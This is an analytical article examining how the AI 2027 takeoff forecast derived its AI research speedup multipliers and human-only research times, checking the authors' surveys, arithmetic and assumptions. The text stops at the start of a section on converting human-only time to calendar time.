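# The research speedup multipliers in the AI 2027 takeoff forecast: derivation, critiques and revisions

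## The AI 2027 forecast and what a research speedup multiplier measures

AI 2027 is a fictional scenario, backed by numerical forecasts, about how artificial intelligence might get from the systems of 2025 to machines far better than people at every kind of thinking. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024, when he left because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student; and Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the drafts for readability.

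*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals and concentrates on AIs that can speed up AI research. In March 2027, its AI takes over all the coding in that research, and by December 2027 the company has superintelligence. Between those dates, the story splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the company slows down. *AI 2027* justifies such a rapid change, in only nine months, by estimating that at four successive levels of ability, AI makes progress in algorithms 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 times faster than humans would alone.

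Two of the five, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), set out those numbers in a companion document, *Takeoff Forecast*. They estimate how long it would take to get from automated coding to superintelligence, a period they call takeoff. Their forecast is conditional on automated coding arriving in March 2027, as it does in the story.

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said the team did the takeoff forecast fairly late, when changing the pace of the story would have meant a lot of rewriting. He said the forecast informed the spacing of the milestones, and that otherwise the team mainly used it to explain their reasoning. An error in a multiplier would therefore undermine their stated grounds for a fast takeoff, but it would not automatically have changed the dates in the story.

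In a November 2025 note on the AI 2027 website, the authors explained that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year, and that their medians, or even-odds dates, were somewhat later. The median falls after the mode because the probability trails off over many later years. For the arrival of automated coding, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch, 2025) gives medians of 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Nikola Jurkovic and 2033 for the forecasters at the firm FutureSearch. Kokotajlo's median for human-level or better AI was 2027 when the writing began, but Lifland told AXRP that it had moved later by the time of publication.

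### How an AI company does research

AI software researchers choose an experiment, code it, run it on their company's chips and interpret the result, which suggests the next experiment. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide these steps into experiment selection (having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results) and experiment implementation (coding, running and monitoring experiments).

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast describes a typical month in which most of the company's compute (computing power) goes into one big training run. Several teams share the rest. Each does about one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to catch bugs. Ideas that work at the smallest scale are tested at successively larger scales, and the few that keep working go into the main run. Little compute sits idle, because one team's experiments use the chips while another team writes code.

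An AI that codes very fast would therefore speed up one part of the cycle and leave people waiting on the others. AI 2027 predicts that AI will master implementation first, because it is much easier to check whether code works than whether somebody picked the right experiment. Choosing good experiments and learning the right things from them is a skill called research taste. Taste is especially important to the forecast because it saves chips as well as time. A company that learns twice as much from each experiment will progress twice as fast on the same hardware. In the story, the AI of January 2027 is nearly as good as the top human experts at engineering, but its taste is only as good as that of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile.

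All of this work goes into improving algorithms, which is one of the two sources of progress in AI. The other is using more compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines better software as software that lets a developer reach a given level of capability with less training compute, or equivalently a higher level with the same compute. "Algorithms" here includes training data and training methods, and AI 2027 also counts whole changes of approach, such as the move from game-playing systems to large language models. Forecasters often combine the two sources into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms and data. Doubling both increases effective compute fourfold.

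### The four milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide takeoff by four levels of AI. Their definitions include conditions on speed, numbers and cost as well as skill.

The first is the superhuman coder. With 5% of its compute, the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and each agent must on average finish the coding tasks in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best coder. The authors add several clarifications:

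- The 30-times speed refers to the time a task takes. The agent need not think or type 30 times faster, and time spent waiting for experiments does not count.
- One agent may consist of several copies of the model working together.
- The agents must have enough range to do the same for other top coders with different specialities.
- The number of human researchers is the one that the authors projected in 2025 for a company without research automation, so a company cannot lower the bar by hiring fewer people.

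The 5% is roughly the share of compute that AI 2027 expected a leading company to spend on running research AIs by that point. The definition doesn't cover choosing and ranking experiments. In the story, OpenBrain nearly meets the standard, using 6% of its compute to run 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 copies of the best human coder at 30 times normal speed. Having 30 times as many coders, each working 30 times as fast, yields 900 times as much coding as the human staff could do if all of them were as good as the company's best coder. AI 2027 translates this into a speedup of only 5, which gives some idea of how much it already allows for the rest of the research cycle.

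A superhuman AI researcher meets the same conditions for everything the best human researcher does, including research taste. At that point AI does all the labour.

The superintelligent AI researcher is harder to define, since there is no human to compare it with. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it as better than the company's best researcher by twice the gap between the best and median researchers. They measure the gap as a ratio, so doubling it means squaring the ratio. If the best researcher's labour were worth three times the median researcher's, the AI's would be worth nine times the best researcher's, not counting its advantages in speed and number of copies. Agent-5, which OpenBrain deploys in November 2027 in the racing ending of AI 2027, fits this description.

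Artificial superintelligence extends the idea to every cognitive task. In each field the AI must be twice as far above the best professional as that professional is above the median one, and here the authors compare across the whole profession rather than within one company. These last two definitions carry a human scale well past the last human on it. That is a reasonable way to make the words precise, but it assumes that ability continues on the same scale up there, and nobody has an example to check it against. (The authors changed some of the milestones when they rebuilt the model in December 2025.)

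### What the multiplier counts

The numbers 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 are values of the AI R&D progress multiplier. AI 2027 defines this as the number of weeks an AI company would need without AI help to make as much algorithmic progress as it makes in one week with it. A multiplier of 1 means AI makes no difference. In the story, OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026, which means its algorithmic progress is 50% faster than it would be without AI.

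Estimating the multiplier properly requires imagining two versions of the same company, one that uses its AIs as it likes and one that may not use any AI from after 2024 to speed up its algorithmic progress. Neither version may add much compute, so the multiplier excludes compute growth. The authors suggest limiting increases to about 1%, both in total compute and in the size of the largest training run.

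The multiplier also excludes some uses of AI. The company without AI help may still use a model in what Kokotajlo and Lifland call a "static role", such as generating synthetic training data or being the subject of an experiment. Both versions of the company get those benefits, so they cancel out. The multiplier therefore measures only the effect of AI doing what human researchers do now, such as proposing experiments, coding them and improving the training process. They concede that the rules look inelegant, and the border is blurry. For example, an AI that generates data using a fixed recipe does not count towards the multiplier, but one that improves the recipe does.

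The multiplier is measured against human researchers at the future date in question. For a superhuman coder in March 2027, the baseline is the staff and compute that OpenBrain would have had that month if its earlier growth had continued. A multiplier of 5 therefore does not mean five times the pace of 2025. The forecast uses a projected workforce because, with the actual one, a company could raise its multiplier by laying off employees whom AI had made redundant, even though its AI had not changed. It also uses OpenBrain's projected staff and compute as the baseline for other companies. Under this strict definition, a rival's multiplier measures the capability of its AI and does not directly give the rival's actual pace.

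The multiplier covers everything that takes time, including running experiments, so an AI that halves the time spent coding leaves it well below 2. It is also relative to the speed of research by humans alone. In an example AI 2027 gives, human research has been halving the cost of training a model of a certain quality every year, and AI then brings a multiplier of 100. The cost now halves every 3.65 days, but if human researchers would have run into hard limits after five to ten years, the AIs run into the same limits after 18 to 37 days.

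Nobody can observe the same company working without AI, so any multiplier is an estimate of a counterfactual. For small values, people who work in a laboratory can guess how long last month's work would have taken without their AI tools. A multiplier of 2,000 is harder to estimate, because it equates one week of work with about 38 years of research by a large human staff with almost no new chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that advanced AIs might make discoveries humans would never make, which would make the multiplier infinite, and they write that they are not sure how to handle this.

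### From algorithmic progress to total progress

A multiplier of 5 makes algorithms improve five times faster, but AI as a whole speeds up by less because its progress also depends on growth in compute. AI 2027 estimates that better algorithms and growth in compute each contribute about half of the progress.

Say that in a normal year each source contributes one unit, for a total of two. With a superhuman coder, algorithms contribute five units while compute, growing as before, still contributes one. Six units against two is three times the normal pace. Put generally, if algorithms supply a share *s* of normal progress and the multiplier is *m*, total progress speeds up by

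*s* × *m* + (1 − *s*).

The units add up in this way because effective compute is the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency. If each normally triples in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. Five years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year would raise efficiency by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. With the usual tripling of compute, effective compute would grow by a factor of 729, the same as in three normal years (9 × 9 × 9).

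Kokotajlo and colleagues make the same conversion in the story but round the numbers, so 4 times the algorithmic progress becomes roughly 2 times the total (the formula gives 2.5). At this end of the range, the result depends a good deal on the assumption that algorithms supply half of normal progress. If they supplied only a tenth, a multiplier of 5 would multiply total progress by only 1.4. The takeoff forecast, unlike the story, allows for no growth in training compute, so a multiplier of 5 gives five units of progress against the usual two, or 2.5 times the normal pace.

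The table lists the multipliers alongside the dates in the story's racing ending and the forecast's medians. The total progress column applies the formula with a share of one half.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Total progress, if compute grows as before | Date in the story | Forecast median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 3 | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 13 | August 2027 | July 2027 |
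| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | about 125 | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | about 1,000 | December 2027 | April 2028 |

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast bases its multipliers on small surveys, breakdowns of the research process and a fair amount of guesswork. The story does not follow them exactly. It has a multiplier of 4 when the superhuman coder arrives, then 10 in June 2027, 25 in August and 50 in September. It also reaches superintelligence four months before the forecast's median date. Even with the superhuman coder fixed at March 2027, the forecast's 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

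The multipliers matter for who leads because a lead of a given number of months represents more progress when research is faster. In August 2027, OpenBrain's AIs give it a multiplier of 25, while its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has a multiplier of 10 and trails by two months. At a multiplier of 25, two months of research produces just over four years of algorithmic progress at the human pace. By November, in the racing ending of AI 2027, DeepCent is three months behind.

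## How the authors arrived at 5x, 25x, 250x and 2,000x

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the 5 and the 25 separately, then multiplied 25 by about 10 to get 250, and 250 by 8 to get 2,000. An error in the 25 therefore carries through to both larger numbers. If the 25 should have been 12, for example, the 250 should have been about 120 and the 2,000 about 1,000. An error in the 5 affects only the multiplier for the superhuman coder.

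Lifland told AXRP that the numbers came from rough calculations and surveys, some of which the team ran itself, and that the forecast is very sensitive to them. He chose some of the forecast's parameters and Kokotajlo chose others. They did not have time to estimate each one independently. They describe the result as closer to Kokotajlo's view than Lifland's, although both found it plausible overall.

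### The superhuman coder

Because superhuman coders would be so fast and numerous, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that the coding part of research would go about 100 times faster and take negligible time. The rest of the research cycle would hardly speed up.

The company gains a huge supply of cheap code, so the estimate depends on how well the company can use that code to get more research out of the same chips. The authors list four ways it could do this.

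The biggest gain comes from what Kokotajlo and Lifland call flexible prioritization. Suppose a company's best team has 20% of the compute. They guess that giving it all of the compute, five times as much, would make it only about 1.5 times faster, because the chips would often sit idle while people wrote code. That isn't enough to justify taking compute from everybody else. With superhuman coders, the next experiment would be ready soon after the last one finished, so the team could go about five times faster, and the company could put all its compute into its most valuable project for a while. They guess that this would make research as a whole 1.5 to 3 times faster.

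Plentiful coding labour would also help teams find smaller versions of their experiments, and the company could move people towards research that needs little compute, such as building scaffolds (the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks). AIs could reduce wasted compute by checking every experiment for bugs before it started, watching it as it ran and stopping it once the result was clear. The authors point out that even medium-sized experiments at frontier companies commonly run overnight with nobody watching. Lastly, each experiment could test several variables at once or rule out more alternative explanations.

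They weigh these gains against one loss. Copies of the same AI share the same blind spots, and only the remaining humans can offer a fresh perspective.

| Effect of having superhuman coders | Guessed speedup | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritization | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| Less waste | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.28 |
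| Lack of diversity | 0.8 to 1 | 0.89 |
| All five multiplied | | 5.8 |

The geometric midpoint of a range is the square root of the product of its two ends, which is the natural middle for factors that multiply. The product of the five midpoints is 5.8, which matches the figure Kokotajlo and Lifland report from Guesstimate, an online tool for calculating with uncertain numbers.

Their 90% interval of 3.4 to 10 is also correct if each range is itself a 90% interval and the five guesses are independent. Independence keeps the interval narrow because guesses that are too high tend to offset guesses that are too low. But the guesses could easily be wrong in the same direction. If easily produced code saved much less compute than the authors think, most of the factors would be too high. The product is 1.9 with every factor at the bottom of its range and 18 with every factor at the top. The authors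 do say that their actual uncertainty is wider than the interval.

The authors go from 5.8 to 5 by judgement rather than calculation. They give two reasons for going higher: superhuman coders would help somewhat with choosing experiments, and they could quickly build richer environments in which to train new models. They also give three reasons for going lower: there may be bottlenecks that nobody has thought of, the time people spend thinking and planning may limit progress sooner than expected, and the same kind of breakdown gives an implausibly high answer for the superhuman AI researcher. They settle on 5 and repeat that it is "just a guess", which could be much too low or much too high. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the whole forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

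### The superhuman AI researcher: a breakdown that gave 417

Superhuman AI researchers would take over choosing and interpreting experiments as well as coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated the resulting speedup by extending their breakdown for the superhuman coder.

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast started from the coder's 5x multiplier and estimated how much more the AI researchers would add. Flexible prioritization, smaller experiments, and better debugging and early stopping each added a factor of 1.5 to 3. Running even fancier experiments added 1.1 to 1.5. Research taste contributed two factors, 2 to 8 because so many AIs would think about each choice and 1.5 to 5 because each would think better. The penalty for lack of diversity grew, to a factor between 0.3 and 1, because blind spots matter more when the same AI chooses the direction of research.

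The midpoints of these factors multiply to about 74. Multiplying that by 5 gives about 370, or about 430 with the unrounded 5.8. The published result is 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900.

Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected this figure because it "feels too high", but they don't say which factors are responsible. One likely problem is that the gains overlap. Four of them add to gains that the superhuman coder had already brought, and a company can't save the same wasted compute twice. For example, if AI coders would already have stopped an experiment after an hour, better researchers can save little by stopping it early. The two factors for taste may also be too high, as together they contribute a factor of 11.

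### The superhuman AI researcher: a chain of survey questions

The authors' next attempt starts from a simpler hypothetical, in which each human researcher and engineer at the company is replaced by a digital copy of themselves that works 30 times faster. Nothing else changes, including the number of workers, their abilities and the chips they use.

If compute did not matter, research would go 30 times faster. But the chips run no faster than before, so a copy that does a month of work in about a day has only a thirtieth of the compute that a human researcher has in a month. The authors therefore needed to estimate how much a shortage of compute slows research, and their evidence was two informal polls.

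On Twitter, 185 people answered a question about how much faster their research would go with ten times as much compute. About 26% said less than 1.2 times as fast, 37% said more than twice as fast, and the rest fell in between. The median was between 1.2 and 2 times as fast, towards the high end.

The other poll, on Slack, reached a handful of AI safety researchers. Their median answer was that research would go 1.18 times as fast with ten times the compute. They also estimated how fast their research would go with a tenth of the compute, which is the more relevant question. The median of the six answers was 0.6 times the current speed, with a range of 0.2 to 1. Two of the six appear to come from the same person, who said that theoretical research would continue at full speed and empirical research at half speed. Without the answer about theory, which has little to do with work at a frontier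 AI company, the median falls to 0.5.

Kokotajlo and Lifland went even lower, to 0.4, because the people on Slack seemed to do less compute-intensive work than those on Twitter, who probably did less of it than researchers at frontier companies. Adjusting downward for this is sensible, but the size of the adjustment is a guess.

To get from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth, they assumed that each tenfold cut slows research by the same proportion. A thirtyfold cut is log 30 / log 10, or about 1.48, tenfold cuts, so the speed becomes

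0.4^(log 30 / log 10).

They print the result as 0.22, but by this report's own calculation it is 0.26. Thirty times 0.22 is 6.6, which they round up to 7. Thirty times 0.26 is about 7.8, so this step should have been nearly 8.

The slip makes little difference, but the choice of 0.4 makes much more. The Slack poll's median of 0.6 would have given 14, and its lowest answer, 0.2, would have given less than 3. The authors also realised afterwards that AIs don't need to eat or sleep, so an AI that works 30 times faster than a person arguably does 60 or 100 times as much work in a day. Lifland wanted to raise the 7 to about 10 for this reason. Kokotajlo preferred to keep it at 7, partly because he did not want to extrapolate any further from a survey about a tenfold cut in compute.

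The remaining steps go from these fast copies of the existing staff to superhuman AI researchers. After brainstorming what extra workers could usefully do, the authors guess that having 30 times as many would multiply the speedup by 3 (90% interval 1.5 to 6), bringing it to 21x.

Next, every AI would be as good as the company's best researcher. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the authors asked eight of their friends, all current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median. Before seeing the answers, the authors had guessed a factor of 4. The median answer was 6.25, of which research taste alone accounted for 3.25.

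A real company already has some people who are better than its median, so it would gain less than a factor of 6.25 from such a change. The authors assume it would gain half as much on a multiplicative scale, which is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5 (90% interval 1.25 to 5). This brings the running total to 52.5.

Finally, the AIs would mostly be copies of each other. Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that the lack of diversity multiplies the pace of research by between 0.28 and 0.95, or between 0.25 and 0.95 in their summary table. The midpoint is about a half either way, and

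7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.49 ≈ 26.

With the arithmetic corrected, the result would be 28. The published 90% interval is 8 to 139. Treating the ranges as independent gives the same lower end, but an upper end of about 84.

### The superhuman AI researcher: interviews with five people

The third estimate uses a survey published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewer asked each person to imagine that their company had gained 30 AI copies of every employee, each with that employee's abilities but working 30 times faster. The copies came with their own chips, and the compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate.

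The question was how long it would take, in that world, to make the progress in AI capabilities that would normally take 3, 10 or 30 years. Not everybody kept to those periods:

- One researcher thought that 3 years of progress would take 2 years (a speedup of 1.5), and that 30 years of progress would take 10 (a speedup of 3).
- Another put 5 years of progress into 18 months (3.3).
- Another put 60 years into 3 (20).
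- Another put 3 years into about four months (10), but 10 years into 3 or 4 (about 3).
- The last put 3 years into 1 (3), and 10 years into 1 or 2 (between 5 and 10).

Kokotajlo and Lifland give the average of the answers as about 5. They use a log-mean, which averages the logarithms so that one very high answer doesn't dominate. Using each person's answer for the shortest period gives 5.0, and using the 10-year answers where available gives 4.9, so the choice of period makes little difference. The average doesn't show that the researchers disagree about whether the speedup would grow or fade over time.

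The interviewees were imagining something a little different from a superhuman AI researcher, so Kokotajlo and Lifland made two adjustments to the estimate of 5. The interviews covered total progress in AI rather than algorithms alone, so they doubled the 5 to 10. (With an even split between algorithms and compute, a total speedup of 5 strictly implies a multiplier of 9.) The interviews also assumed copies of every employee, so they multiplied by the same 2.5 as before to account for raising everybody to the level of the best. The result is 25, close to their published figure of 24, which has a 90% interval of 5 to 112.

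### How much the agreement is worth

The survey chain gave 26 and the interviews gave 24. Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two estimates were so close. They considered both more reliable than the breakdown that gave 417, and adopted 25.

The agreement between the two estimates looks less impressive because both include the factor of 2.5 from the survey of eight friends, so any error in it would move them together. This factor is not too worrying, though, since each estimate would still have been about 20 if the authors had used their own prior guess of 4 instead of the survey's 6.25.

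A bigger problem is that the authors apply the penalty for lack of diversity, which halves the result, to the survey chain but not to the interviews. The five researchers were imagining copies of all their colleagues, who would be as varied as the original staff, so replacing them with copies of a few top researchers should reduce diversity here too. Applying the penalty to both estimates gives 26 and 12. Leaving it out of both, on the grounds that the definition of a superhuman AI researcher already requires a wide range of expertise, gives 52 and 24. Either way, the estimates differ by about a factor of two.

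That would still be decent agreement for estimates this rough. But the 90% intervals run from 8 to 139 and from 5 to 112, so it took a good deal of luck for the two medians to fall within 2 of each other.

The samples are also tiny and skewed. Forethought found its interviewees through its authors' professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect relatively quick progress. The other survey of company staff went to the forecasters' friends. It is hard to know how much this biases the answers, but people who expect quick progress probably also expect larger gains from automation.

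*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* considers a similar company, with 200,000 AI copies that match the best human researcher and work 50 times faster. Its best guess for the speedup is around 20. It argues that if having far fewer and far slower staff would badly slow a company down, having far more and far faster staff should speed it up by at least as much. This makes 25 look less odd, though the estimate also rests on intuition, not measurement.

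The authors based the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 only on the breakdown. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, about 17 times the 25 they accepted instead. They acknowledge this as a reason to think that 5 may be too high.

Some other evidence suggests that breakdowns of this kind give estimates that are too high. The five interviewees also estimated the gains from individual improvements, such as experiments without bugs, better experimental design and smaller experiments. When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied these together, the average was 14, almost three times the 5 that the same people had given for the overall pace. They attributed the gap to the uncertainty of the questions and the short time people had to think about them. But part of the gap may come from the questions themselves. According to Forethought, most of the individual figures describe how much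 sooner the experimental part of a project would finish, and the whole project would speed up by less than that.

Cutting 417 to 25 nearly halves it on a logarithmic scale. If the coder's 5.8 is too high by the same proportion, the corrected figure is about 2.6, or about 2.9 using the interviewees' gap between 14 and 5 instead. These figures are only illustrative. The excess in the 417 might come entirely from factors that the authors added for the AI researcher, above all taste, in which case the breakdown for the coder could be sound. But the forecast contains no evidence that would settle this, and a multiplier of 2 to 3 at the first milestone seems about as well supported as 5.

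### From 25 to 250

The definition places the superintelligent AI researcher above the best human by twice the gap between the median human researcher and the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland could therefore reuse their survey of eight friends. They reason that if moving a whole company from median to best multiplies the pace of research by some factor, moving it up by twice that gap again should further multiply the pace by the square of that factor.

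The AI 2027 takeoff forecast uses the 3.25 for research taste rather than the 6.25 for overall ability, because a company with superhuman AI researchers already has more engineering than it can use, so better engineering would add little. The square of 3.25 is 10.6, which the forecast rounds to 10. Multiplying by 25 gives 250.

The choice between the two survey results matters because squaring magnifies the difference. With 6.25, the factor would have been 39 and the multiplier nearly 1,000. The authors made the cautious choice, and for a good reason. But the same reason seems to apply a step earlier, since superhuman AI researchers would also have more engineering than they could use. Yet the 2.5 in the estimate of 25 is the square root of the full 6.25. Using taste alone would have made that 2.5 a 1.8, lowering the 25 to about 18 and the 250 to about 190.

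A more basic assumption is that each step above the best human is worth as much as the last step below. The survey can't support this, because its questions covered only differences between people at AI companies. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead argue from how research taste varies among humans. It seems to be heavy-tailed, with a few people far better than the rest, and they see no sign of it levelling off at the top. They also cite the very high pay of top researchers. They add that the median researcher at a frontier company probably has at least three times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide.

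They then argue that the best people alive are probably not at the limit of what is possible. If there were a thousand or a million Earths, one would presumably have a researcher with considerably better taste than anybody here, perhaps ten times better, which is roughly the level of the superintelligent AI researcher. Human minds are only a small part of the range of possible minds, so even better taste should be possible. Elsewhere in the forecast, they put the difference between the best humans and the limits of intelligence at a factor of at least 1,000 in choosing experiments alone. They call this reasoning highly speculative and compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea until he can't stand and then wonders how deep it gets miles from shore.

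The best human researcher probably isn't the best possible one. It is much less certain that each further step is worth another factor of 3.25, and that depends on what good taste consists of. The people Forethought interviewed disagreed about this. One said that many researchers are already good at selecting experiments and that noise in the data limits how good anyone can get, so studying past experiments gives limited guidance about what to try next. Another thought that a few experiments are worth vastly more than the rest, so a researcher who could pick them out more reliably would gain a great deal. If the first view is right, the jump from 25 to 250 is far too big.

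### From 250 to 2,000

Kokotajlo and Lifland again count in steps for artificial superintelligence, but here each step is the whole jump from the superhuman to the superintelligent AI researcher. The level of AI research skill required for superintelligence is defined relative to the whole profession, and they think reaching it takes slightly less than one jump. They add only about half a jump for mastering other fields, because they expect much of an AI's skill at AI research to transfer. The total is 1.25 jumps.

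One jump multiplied the pace of research by 10, so 1.25 jumps should multiply it by 10 to the power of 1.25, which is about 18. That would have made the final multiplier about 4,400. The authors reduce the 18 to 8 because they expect *r* to fall as AI approaches the limits of intelligence. Here *r* is the number of times that AI research ability doubles for each doubling of the total effort put into research. Eight times 250 is 2,000. (The forecast describes the 8 as a multiple of the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier, but that would give only 200, so it must mean the superintelligent AI researcher's.)

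The authors didn't calculate the 8, and their reason for it is odd. A lower *r* means that each gain in ability takes more effort, so superintelligence would take longer to reach. But the definition fixes how capable a superintelligence is, however long it takes to build, so it isn't clear why a lower *r* should make it less useful for research. Perhaps the authors meant that higher ability also adds less to progress near the limits. That would be a reason to reduce the 18, but they don't make this argument.

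Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* illustrates what a speedup of this size could involve. AIs could reach 2,500x by choosing experiments 10 times better, learning 5 times as much from each, avoiding the bugs that would have spoiled half of them, and using 25 times less compute per experiment. The essay points out that any one of these would be a remarkable achievement, and the speedup requires all of them at once, with their effects multiplying in full. The 417 figure came from the same kind of multiplication.

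In AI 2027, the multiplier continues past 2,000 and reaches 1,000,000 by 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that they put little effort into this last figure because the story would be basically the same if the multiplier levelled off at 1,000.

### An alternative the authors did not finish

Lifland had tried a more mechanical approach in early 2024. *Pseudocode for the model* describes a simulation in which ten research teams work through a pool of 10,000 experiments. Each experiment has its own design, programming, running and analysis times and its own expected gain in algorithmic efficiency. A team with a taste of 5 draws five experiments at random and carries out the one with the highest expected gain per unit of working time, so taste is clearly defined and its effect can be measured.

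Such a model would calculate the overall speedup by simulation instead of taking a guess as an input. The simulation would include the time teams spend waiting for experiments to run, so nobody would have to estimate separately how much that slows them down. It would still have relied partly on judgement, because Lifland set by hand how much faster each kind of work would go as AI improved. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the approach had some promise but did not find time to explore it in detail.

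The simulation used for the takeoff forecast treats 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 as exact values. The authors say they had no time to model uncertainty about the multipliers. The published range of dates therefore doesn't reflect the survey chain's interval of 8 to 139 for the superhuman AI researcher.

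## How the multipliers turn a century of human research into one year

A multiplier gives the speed of research. To turn it into a date, Kokotajlo and Lifland also had to estimate how much research lies between one milestone and the next. They measured this in human-only time, the number of years OpenBrain's human researchers would need to reach the next milestone without the new AI. They assumed that the company's staff and chips stay fixed and that no training run uses more computing than the one that produced the superhuman coder.

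The AI 2027 takeoff forecast's median estimates for humans working without AI are 4 years from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher, 19 more to the superintelligent AI researcher, and 95 more to superintelligence. These add up to 118 years. A real company would keep hiring and buying chips, so the total isn't a prediction that humans alone would need until the 2140s.

Lifland told AXRP that the time humans alone would need can be divided by the multiplier because both refer to the same stage of research, with the same diminishing returns. If humans would need three years and AI makes research five times faster, the step takes 0.6 years. He also called the human-only times the biggest weakness of the method, because it is hard to know how to ask anybody about them. Researchers can guess how much better their best colleague is than a typical one, but nobody has worked at a company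 that had a superhuman coder and didn't use it. Kokotajlo had ideas about some of the times, and Lifland roughly extrapolated from those to the later milestones.

### Four years to a superhuman AI researcher

For the first step, Kokotajlo and Lifland consider four possibilities for what the superhuman coder might lack:

- Nothing, or almost nothing (15%). People are bad at guessing which skills AI will find hard, and research skill may come along with coding skill. The human-only time is zero.
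- New training environments, meaning practice tasks on which a model learns, that need no more compute than the coder's did (25%). The AI might practise managing a team of coding AIs, or predicting the results of experiments. This takes 2 years, with an 80% interval of 1 to 4.
- Training environments that need much more compute, perhaps because the AI has to practise on very long projects (30%). Humans would first have to make the algorithms more efficient, which takes about 5 years (2 to 15).
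- A scientific advance, for example because existing methods need too much data or can't learn where nobody can check the answer (30%). This also takes about 5 years (2 to 15).

They approximate the last three cases with a single distribution that has a median of 4 years and an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10.

For the scientific case, the takeoff forecast's main evidence that the gap would take years rather than decades to close is the past decade of progress, such as the advance in game-playing systems from AlphaGo to EfficientZero. The forecast also argues that most barriers to automating research must already have been overcome, since it assumes superhuman coding arrived in March 2027. That follows only if coding and research are hard for the same reasons. One possible barrier the forecast itself mentions is that code is much easier to check than research is to judge, and a superhuman coder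 could arrive with that problem still unsolved.

### Nineteen years to a superintelligent AI researcher

The next estimate comes from a simple model of diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that each doubling of the total research effort so far improves AI's research ability by the same factor. By definition, the superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median one. Getting from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one therefore takes twice as many doublings as getting from an AI that matches the median OpenBrain researcher to a superhuman one.

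They estimate that by the time AI matches the median researcher, the field will have accumulated about 10 years' worth of research, counted at the 2025 rate. They then give humans 5 more years to reach the superhuman AI researcher. This is the 4 years from the previous step plus a little extra, because AI probably matches the median researcher slightly before the superhuman coder arrives. (They put the extra at 0 to 3 months of calendar time, which they convert to 0 to 3 human-only years. At five times human speed, three months is only 1.25 years, but the slip matters little because they added about one.)

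Going from 10 years of research to 15 multiplies the total by 1.5. Twice as many doublings multiply it by 1.5², or 2.25, which brings it to 33.75 years. Humans would therefore have to add 18.75 years, which rounds to 19. If the first stretch takes *h* years instead of 5, the second takes

(10 + *h*)³ / 100 − (10 + *h*).

The range is so wide because of the cube. The authors' 80% interval for *h* is 1 to 25 years, which the formula turns into 2.3 to 394 years. Their simulation gives 2.3 to 380 years.

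The upper end seems to rest partly on an inconsistency. To support the wide range for *h*, the takeoff forecast cites a 90th percentile of 20 years for getting from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher, but its own distribution for that step has a 90th percentile of 10 years. Using 10 and adding the same 3 years would lower the upper end of *h* from 25 to 13, and the 380 to about 100.

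### Ninety-five years to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland again measure the last step in jumps the size of the one from the superhuman to the superintelligent AI researcher. They had put the distance to superintelligence at 1.25 jumps, but here they use 1.5 because, they say, *r* will be "increasing". They presumably mean decreasing, since a higher *r* would make the step shorter.

One jump multiplied the total research effort by 2.25, so 1.5 jumps multiply it by about 3.4. That raises the total from 34 years to about 114, adding about 80 years of human research. The simulation, which draws each input from a range of possible values, gives a median of 95 years.

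Its 80% interval is 2.4 to 1,000,000 years. The number of jumps is an exponent in this calculation, and the authors' range for it is 0.3 to 7.5. With 7.5 jumps and everything else at its median, humans would need almost 15,000 years. The authors think the top of the interval is probably too high, but they find it conceivable that progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow that much.

This is the largest of the three human-only times and the least well argued. A commenter on the essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* made this point, and one of the forecast's authors agreed that they hadn't justified the step thoroughly because they "didn't get around to it". The author gave two reasons to expect AI research skill to carry over to other fields. An AI that can pursue long projects in varied situations should be able to do so in other fields, and one that learns from very little data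 could quickly pick up whatever a new field requires. These reasons support a fairly small extra jump, but they don't establish whether it should be half a jump or three.

### From human-only time to calendar time

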